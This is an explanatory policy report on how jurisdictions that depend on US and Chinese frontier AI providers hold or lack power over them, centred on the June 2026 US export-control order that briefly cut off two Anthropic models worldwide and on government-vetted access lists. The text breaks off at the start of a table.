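# How power is divided among jurisdictions that depend on the same frontier AI providers

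## Who supplies frontier AI, who depends on it, and who can give orders

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies develop them, nearly all in the United States and China, and people elsewhere mostly use them as a service over the internet. When someone in Nairobi or Lisbon types a question, it travels to a data centre, often in another country, where specialised chips run the model and send back an answer. Running a trained model this way is called inference. A provider is a company that develops a model and offers it to others, and "compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run models.

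Hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries now rely on frontier AI services, and their governments want those services to obey local law. But these governments often have little power over the provider, and another state may be able to order it to stop serving their countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The European Union is also dependent but is not a state, so "dependent jurisdiction" is a more accurate term for any state or union that relies on frontier models or compute controlled from elsewhere.

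### The supply chain

The supply chain for frontier AI begins with the machines that make chips. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as "unique to ASML".

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that run AI, but other companies manufacture the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic wafers, which do the calculating, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them. TSMC then joins the logic and memory in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging was the main constraint on production in late 2024 and early 2025. Memory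 has been the main constraint since, and Epoch expects that shortage to last through 2027. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, so a government that wants its own AI chips has to wait behind them for memory.

TSMC's dominance extends beyond AI chips. Counterpoint Research put its share of the pure-foundry market (manufacturing chips to other companies' designs) at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6.4%. China has a domestic chip designer, Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

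The most widely circulated figure for data centres comes from the Sovereign AI Index, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in April 2026 and updated in August. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* puts 90% of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. CNAS based this on older and less certain data from Epoch AI, which found about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025 (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work). Epoch AI has since retired that dataset, which covered an estimated 10–20% of the world total, though it considered the distribution broadly representative. Its newer estimate, which uses customs records, finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, for a combined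 share of a little over four-fifths.

The Chinese share is the less certain of the two. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

An order to a company can cover the compute it owns, wherever that compute is located. By Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every chip, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that compute is outside the United States. The best-known model developers often rent from these companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own little of the compute they use. A government could therefore influence such a developer by giving orders to its cloud provider as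 well as to the developer itself.

CNAS finds that companies in the United States and China developed "virtually all" of the world's top-ranked models, based on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers. The French company Mistral is the usual exception. MeriTalk reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. It is harder for other countries to catch up because the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski.

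The last layer is applications, such as the records software, customer-service tools and coding assistants that people see. Far more companies work at this layer, many of them local, because any developer can write software that sends requests to a model. But an application that depends on one provider's model stops working if the provider withdraws that model, wherever the application's developer is based.

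### Home state, host state, market state and provider

Suppose a hospital in country A uses a model to summarise patients' records. A company in country B made the model, which runs in a data centre in country C. The three governments and the company can each change what happens on the ward, each through a different kind of authority.

B is the home state, where the provider has its headquarters and its managers live, and B's courts can fine or imprison them. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it let the Commerce Department require a licence before technology goes to foreigners. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, without issuing a general rule or publishing criteria. It did so in the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

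C is the host state. It has authority over the building, the cables and the technicians because they are on its territory, where its police can reach them. A is the market state, which regulates what companies sell and what people use on its territory, even when the seller is abroad. This is how the EU's AI Act binds American providers. The provider's power comes from private law and engineering. It owns the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and its contract with the hospital sets out when it may suspend or alter the service.

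| | At once | Slowly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state (B) | Forbid the provider to serve customers in A | Write general safety rules; license customers one by one | Recall weights that others have already copied |
| Host state (C) | Cut the power, search the building, seize machines | Change energy, planning and data law | Make the provider's engineers abroad send updates |
| Market state (A) | Forbid its own hospitals to use the model; block the service | Demand documents, run tests, impose fines, negotiate changes | Lift B's prohibition |
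| Provider | Suspend the hospital's account; swap the model version; tighten filters | Retrain the model; build a national version; move to another data centre | Keep serving A lawfully once B forbids it |

The table does not show that most of A's quick powers take the model away from its own hospital. A can drive a provider out in a day but has few ways to make one stay. A competition authority can sometimes order a dominant company to supply a customer, but this is slow and does not help when B's law is the obstacle. The hospital's contract does not help much either. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity planning does not account for this kind of withdrawal, because the provider has not failed and cannot fix the problem.

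One country can hold several of these positions. The United States is home state to most leading providers, host to most of the compute, and a very large market. If an American company designed the chips in C's data centre, the US government also has a say over whether C can buy more of them. Most countries are only market states and have to rely on slow instruments or persuasion.

### Two theories of where the power lies

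Political scientists were studying this sort of dependence before anyone sold frontier models. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that money and data tend to flow through a few hubs in global networks, because each newcomer gains most by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can cut off an adversary and watch what passes through. Farrell and Newman call the first power the chokepoint effect and the second the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every cell. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions.

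Applied to AI, the theory predicts that home states will eventually withhold models or threaten to, and that their security agencies will take an interest in what providers can see. Providers can see a good deal of what their users do. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. In principle, a provider can also see a foreign ministry's lawful use, unless the contract or the technical set-up prevents it.

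The theory also predicts that exposed countries will try to reduce their dependence, and satellite navigation is a good precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The Europeans, although American allies, paid for their own system, Galileo. China developed BeiDou, Russia restored its GLONASS network, and the three projects together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that assurances will be even less credible for AI, because private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors own it.

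The AI chokepoint is probably weaker than the financial one, though. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, whereas a hospital needs a frontier model because the model is good, and it can move to a second-best one without persuading any other hospital to move too. The home state's power therefore depends on how much better the best model is than the best available alternative, and that gap can shrink. It also depends on the model's weights staying unpublished, because published weights can be copied as easily as encryption software. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, after the knowledge and the software had spread by copying.

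Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, studied the power that jurisdictions have as buyers. Her 2012 article and 2020 book describe the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become global practice without a treaty. When a large market sets a strict standard, companies that want to sell there apply it everywhere if running two product lines costs more than running one. Bradford gives five conditions: a large market, a regulator with the capacity to enforce, a preference for strict rules, a target that cannot easily escape them (consumers, unlike capital, do not move abroad to avoid a law), and a product or process that is costly to divide by country. Foreign legislatures may later copy the rules, often because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to bear the same cost.

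For AI, divisibility is the condition to watch. No company wants to train a frontier model twice, so a rule about how developers document training data or test a model before release has a fair chance of shaping the version released everywhere. But a provider can set filters, features and release dates country by country, and it can postpone a European launch altogether. If Bradford is right, then, rules on training and testing will have more effect abroad than rules on what a model may say or do for a particular user. Indivisibility can also widen the effect of a home state's order. The June 2026 order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough to limit the effect to them.

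The two theories are compatible, since Farrell and Newman explain who can stop a service and Bradford explains who can change one. But dependence on a provider can weaken a market's power to regulate it. A threat to exclude the provider carries weight only if losing the market would hurt the provider more than losing the model would hurt the market, and that becomes harder to believe as hospitals and ministries build the model into their daily work. A market can regulate more boldly if it has a usable alternative.

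### Effective control

Legal authority is thus a poor guide to what a dependent jurisdiction can achieve. Effective control is the practical ability to get results, and four questions test for it:

1. Access: can the jurisdiction keep using the system if the provider or the home state wants to end the service?
2. Information: can it find out what the provider is doing, including which model version is running, what tests showed and what went wrong?
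3. Conduct: can it make the provider change the system or the way it offers it?
4. Substitutes: can it switch to something else, how fast, and with how much loss of quality?

A country can have one kind of power over a frontier AI provider and lack another. For example, it might use its own law to obtain extensive documentation from the provider and still lose the service overnight.

Many governments have tried to reduce their dependence through "sovereign AI" policies, which aim to bring some or all of the supply chain under national control. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) counts 184 such projects in 67 countries as of mid-2026. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS argues that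 a national data centre moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Lawfare, 2026) argues similarly that in American-backed projects abroad, the partner country decides how to configure the system and sets the rules for its use, but the underlying chips, models and cloud remain American in origin or control.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that domestic data centres still bring partial gains when foreign firms build them, and that relying on foreign open-source models is significantly better than relying on foreign proprietary ones. Weak models can also be useful. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, which performs far below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents better than a model from Meta could.

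Woodward and Rogoyski ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer and at what cost. This makes more sense than asking whether a country "has" AI sovereignty, because even the producer states lack it at some layers. The United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories, and Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

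How quickly a cut-off does harm also depends on the layer. If B stops inference, the hospital in A loses its summaries the same day. If B stops chip exports, the chips already installed in A keep working, and A can look for other suppliers until those chips wear out or become too outdated. A hospital that ran an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) on its own server could therefore keep working for years after a cut-off, rather than hours. But it would have to accept whatever the model does worse, and it would need staff who can keep the server running.

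## The US order that switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models made by Anthropic. By the end of the day no customer could use either. This was the first time the department had used export controls to govern access to an AI model, and it kept the controls in place for 18 days. Until then, it had been a hypothetical case that a hospital could lose its model because another country's government intervened.

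### From launch to restoration

Anthropic announced the two models on 9 June. Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps people repair them but also exploit them, so Anthropic limited access to a group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure operators. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access.

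Fable 5, the public version, belonged to the same class of model as Mythos 5 but had extra safeguards that passed certain requests about cybersecurity or biology to a different model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it tested these safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, private firms and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

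The events leading to the order began at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute and competes with it. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that ended with the order. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *The Anthropic episode* (Théodore Christakis) mentions a reported ninety-minute ultimatum.

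At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person in any country, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, although Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. Its other models stayed available.

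Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and an American customer sued the government on 23 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the restriction on Mythos 5, allowing Anthropic to provide it to selected organisations with government approval. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, his letter recorded that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

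Access began to return on 1 July. Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* reports that Fable 5 came back worldwide, but Mythos 5 went to roughly 100 vetted American institutions.

### The disputed jailbreak

The two sides describe the jailbreak very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), sets out the government's version, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export control as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

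Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that the technique described amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws found this way were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic distinguishes this technique from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, though the company expects someone eventually will. It argues that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, no frontier provider could release a new one.

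Anthropic had also begun to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to catch jailbreaks that its safeguards miss. This gives the company a month's record of what its foreign customers have asked, the kind of visibility that Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect describes.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its account has some outside support. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. He also mentions the suspicion that officials were punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

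The suspicion is hard to test, but a later event counts somewhat against it. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners, as Hadas Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company, although OpenAI received a request about an unreleased model rather than a legal order about one already on the market, as Anthropic did.

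### Whether answering a prompt is an export

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department administers the Export Control Reform Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Wilful violation is a crime, as the Justice Department notes in a court filing.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which is addressed to a single company, so the licence requirement took effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific counterparties in China. No previous letter had covered all foreigners worldwide.

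The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence use by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd, since Lutnick's order also covered the citizens of every other country and he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This provision fits a frontier model more naturally. But export controls apply only to exports, and it is unclear whether a provider exports anything when its model answers a prompt.

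Suppose three French citizens, none a permanent resident of the United States, were using Fable 5 on 12 June. One was an engineer at Anthropic's American offices who worked directly with the model's weights. The other two, a lawyer in Boston and a nurse in Lyon, asked the model the same question.

The government's case is strongest for the engineer. Under the "deemed export" rule, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The weights are the technology itself, so access to them is probably a release. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay agree on this, but Rozenshtein adds that the rule might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

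The lawyer in Boston sends text to the model and receives text back, but never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The deemed-export rule applies to her only if the model's answer "releases" its technology, and the Commerce Department's past statements suggest that it does not. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR.

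The nurse in Lyon is abroad, so the government does not need the deemed-export rule. It can argue that Anthropic sent the model out of the country. But if the model ran on American servers, only its answer left the country.

The government could reply in two ways. One is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A user who can extract a model's abilities this way arguably receives the technology bit by bit, and Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility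 of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make model access one.

The other reply, which Rozenshtein considers arguable, is that some of the model's answers, rather than the model itself, could be controlled technology. The EAR define technology to include information necessary for the development or use of other controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could meet that definition, and the user plainly receives it. Most answers contain no such information, so to justify a ban on all foreign access the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not hold back the dangerous ones, which again depends on the disputed jailbreak.

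On 15 June, the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". The published text weakened the argument about the models' answers, because Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name without specifying any kind of output or any controlled item that the outputs would help to make.

The case against the order therefore looks stronger for the lawyer and the nurse. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. According to Rozenshtein, this is why the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The act would extend the controls to remote access. An order limited to the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis, but ordinary customers abroad would have kept their access.

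The government's other legal options were no better. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Its Berman Amendment also protects "informational materials", which might include a text-generating service. Christakis adds that the Defense Production Act is meant for directing production, not forbidding it, and that no American agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act on drugs.

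The weakness of the legal case made little difference at first. A company that ignores an "is informed" letter risks prosecution if the letter turns out to be valid, so it has good reason to comply before challenging it.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Legion is American, but its development team included Canadians who worked from Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension.

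Legion argued that no statute authorised the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) lists the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA among the laws Legion said the government had exceeded. Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion further argued that no current export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models.

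Rasser thinks Legion's claim under the major questions doctrine was the most consequential. The doctrine requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it can claim a power of great economic or political importance. It was central to the case in which the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs in February 2026. A court that applied the doctrine to AI could have forced the executive to go to Congress before restricting another model.

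No court ruled on whether the directive was lawful. Legion asked the court to set it aside and said it would also seek a preliminary order against its enforcement, but the government lifted the controls a week after the suit began. On 7 July, Emily Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. The Commerce Department could therefore use the same legal theory again. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had given this risk as his reason for suing, and in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* he asks what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

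Anthropic took no part in Legion's lawsuit. It complied with the order while disputing it, and negotiated with Lutnick. When reporters asked about the suit, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Anthropic was already fighting the US government over a military contract, and that dispute shows other ways a home state can put pressure on a provider. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. On 3 March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally determined that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts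 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A federal court in California set aside one designation on 27 August, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product under the statute by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks that the full court will probably agree to rehear it. A company that depends on Washington for contracts, licences and legal permission to operate must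 consider all three when deciding whether to resist an order on behalf of its foreign customers.

### What users abroad lost

The letter reached Anthropic at 11:21 pm in Paris and almost 3 am on Saturday in Delhi. Foreign customers had no warning. Their governments apparently had none either, since Christakis criticises Washington for not consulting or notifying its allies. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers later noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was switched off.

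The order gave no exemption to the organisations Anthropic had selected to use Mythos 5 for cyber defence. They lost a tool for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as energy, water, health and telecommunications systems. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, names France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among the countries affected. More than 120 cybersecurity specialists signed an open letter to the Commerce Department opposing the order.

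The United Kingdom had the best claim to special treatment. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, so the British government probably knew more about the model than almost any other foreign government did. The institute was still evaluating both models when it lost access, The Next Web reports. Britain's good information about the provider gave it no power over the US government, which then refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's direct request for an exemption.

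The loss was limited because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept running. A hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise records could probably have switched to one of them with a modest loss of quality, if its software allowed it. Mythos 5 was harder to replace, because few models came close to it at finding flaws. A user who moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 was still exposed to US orders, since the government could send OpenAI a letter too.

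Foreign customers had no procedure for challenging the order. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, so it was up to Anthropic to apply for a licence or negotiate the order's removal. A customer could wait for the outcome or sue in an American court, as Legion did. Even Legion, an American company with a base in the country, had not received a ruling by the time the models came back.

### "Kill switch" or security measure

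European politicians quickly described the order as a "kill switch". Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, said that it disproved the claim that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Alarm in France extended from Jordan Bardella on the far right, who called for support for Mistral, to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left, who spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the order further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, but that measures to achieve it should not discriminate against partners.

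G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still offline. President Emmanuel Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said that democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme but did not agree on one.

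Macron was using the leverage that a market state has over a provider's home state. Foreign customers can hold back new contracts or spread their work over several suppliers, but American companies would feel the effect slowly, over months or years. This leverage may still have had some influence in June. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. But Ghaffary and Eastland attribute the lifting of the controls mainly to Anthropic's success in reassuring the White House about its guardrails. No one has reported that the allies took part in that negotiation.

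Christakis, who holds a chair in the legal and regulatory implications of AI in Grenoble, shares many of the Europeans' complaints but rejects the claim that Washington was targeting Europe. He points out that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans. They had no clear and immediate power to order this, and the strongest tool available was export control, which inherently distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. He therefore attributes the order's distinction by nationality to the statute and sees it as little evidence of what the officials wanted. Americans lost the models when everyone else did, and officials seemed content with that.

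He also criticizes the order for using nationality, a poor proxy for danger. It covered a French engineer who was protecting a hospital's network but not an American criminal. Still, he thinks Europeans who responded that they were better off without these models were giving bad advice, since European banks and hospitals need the same tools to close security holes before attackers find them. He finds the anger at the order ironic, because European governments have long argued for the kind of caution the US showed when it restricted a powerful model after someone had reportedly bypassed its safeguards.

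Christakis is probably right about intent in the first two weeks, but his argument fits the return of Mythos 5 less well. If Maldonado's account is correct, Americans and foreigners no longer shared the loss, because the first institutions to get the model back were all American, while organisations abroad that had used it before 12 June were still waiting. Officials may have had good security reasons for starting with American organisations, which they could vet easily.

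A cut-off can harm a dependent jurisdiction even when nobody intends it to. If Christakis is right, hospitals in other countries lost a service because the US government fell out with one company over a reported flaw, although nobody had meant to harm them. A dependent government can try to deter a hostile cut-off by threatening to retaliate, but it has much less chance of deterring an accidental one, because the officials who cause it are not thinking about that country.

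The next order could also be more selective. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality. In June, American customers lost the models too because there were no such checks, which gave the government a domestic reason to settle. Once providers can sort users by nationality, the government could cut off foreigners and leave Americans connected, with much less political damage to itself.

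### What has changed in the law

Maldonado points out that the government and Anthropic reached their settlement through private letters, and that nobody has published a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government's concern. An executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release.

The disagreement is mostly about procedure, and few people argue that the government should have no power of this kind. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

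Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency and, separately, to give it a narrow emergency power. In response to an acute threat, the agency would spend 72 hours checking the specific claim against what it already knew about the model. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency published a written determination within 30 days. Its remedies would range from requiring a patch to restricting access, and courts could review them. Maldonado proposes written notice, time for the company to fix the flaw and a way to appeal. She would also require the government to show, before restricting a hosted American model, that open-weight or foreign systems don't already offer the same capability.

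Either proposal would have made the June shutdown less likely. But both give rights mainly to the provider, and a hospital in Lyon would benefit only as long as the provider chose to use them. Rasser does offer allied governments mutual recognition of security evaluations, which would let each country rely on another's tests. He argues that they have reason to join because they already depend on American models and would learn things about those models from an American review that they could not find out alone.

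Congress had enacted neither proposal when Rasser and Maldonado wrote. The Remote Access Security Act would not protect customers abroad, and it would remove the main legal objection to the June order.

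## Selective access: which governments and firms may use restricted models

The June order cut off everyone's access to two models, but restrictions on the strongest models in 2026 more often limited access to a list of approved organisations. Anthropic drew up its own list in April. By the summer the White House had a say in who was on it, and a foreign government that wanted to be added had to satisfy both.

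### How the White House gained a say

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, in April 2026 and offered it to roughly fifty organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that experts had missed in 27 years of testing. Members could use it to find and repair such flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. No law required Anthropic to limit the release or to consult anyone about which organisations to include.

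Within weeks, the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand Glasswing to 120 organisations, citing national security and the availability of compute, according to Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, a research institute. The block cannot have lasted long in that form, because about 150 organisations had access by early June. But limited compute can give a home state a motive to keep out even foreign users it trusts, because every new member uses chips that could serve someone else.

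On 2 June President Trump gave the government a more formal role through an executive order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days with a model before release. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, and a classified benchmark measures their cyber capabilities, according to Hogue-Spears in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*. The order does not require developers to obtain a licence. But the law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the framework is voluntary, because the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after the order, even though Anthropic had given the government a preview. A company that stays out of the framework could face the same treatment.

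On 26 June, Anthropic and OpenAI each made models available to a government-approved list of users. The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about a hundred selected American institutions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two sister models to a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a "repeatable process" for later models (Combs 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). It released the models broadly on 9 July.

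A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". This was legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. An informal request also gives a foreign customer less recourse than an order does, because there is no document to challenge in court, such as the letter Legion had.

*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves, with OpenAI using a cyber programme called Daybreak. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House denied the story. *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Reporter.gr) reports an official's reply that all cooperation is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models.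 Both accounts could be true if a company chooses its own release date but first discusses with the US government who will get access, which is roughly what OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6.

The rules were still unclear in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports confusion outside the administration about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies the most advanced models before public release, and describes membership as possibly among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. A coalition from left and right called on the White House to publish its review framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the framework but most open-source developers had not. If American companies could not tell how to qualify, a bank in Tokyo or a ministry in New Delhi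 had even less information.

China's rules for releasing AI services are intrusive but published. Since 2023, a provider whose public AI service could sway opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. Hogue-Spears counts 346 services that had filed by April 2025. Those rules govern release inside China. Meetings held in August 2026 matter more to foreign customers, because China's Ministry of Commerce discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to their most advanced models. A country that switches from American providers to Chinese ones may find that they also limit which foreign customers can use their models.

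### Who got access abroad

Foreign governments and firms mostly depended on a provider's willingness to serve them and on Washington's not objecting.

| Who | Access | Limits and interruptions |
|---|---|---|
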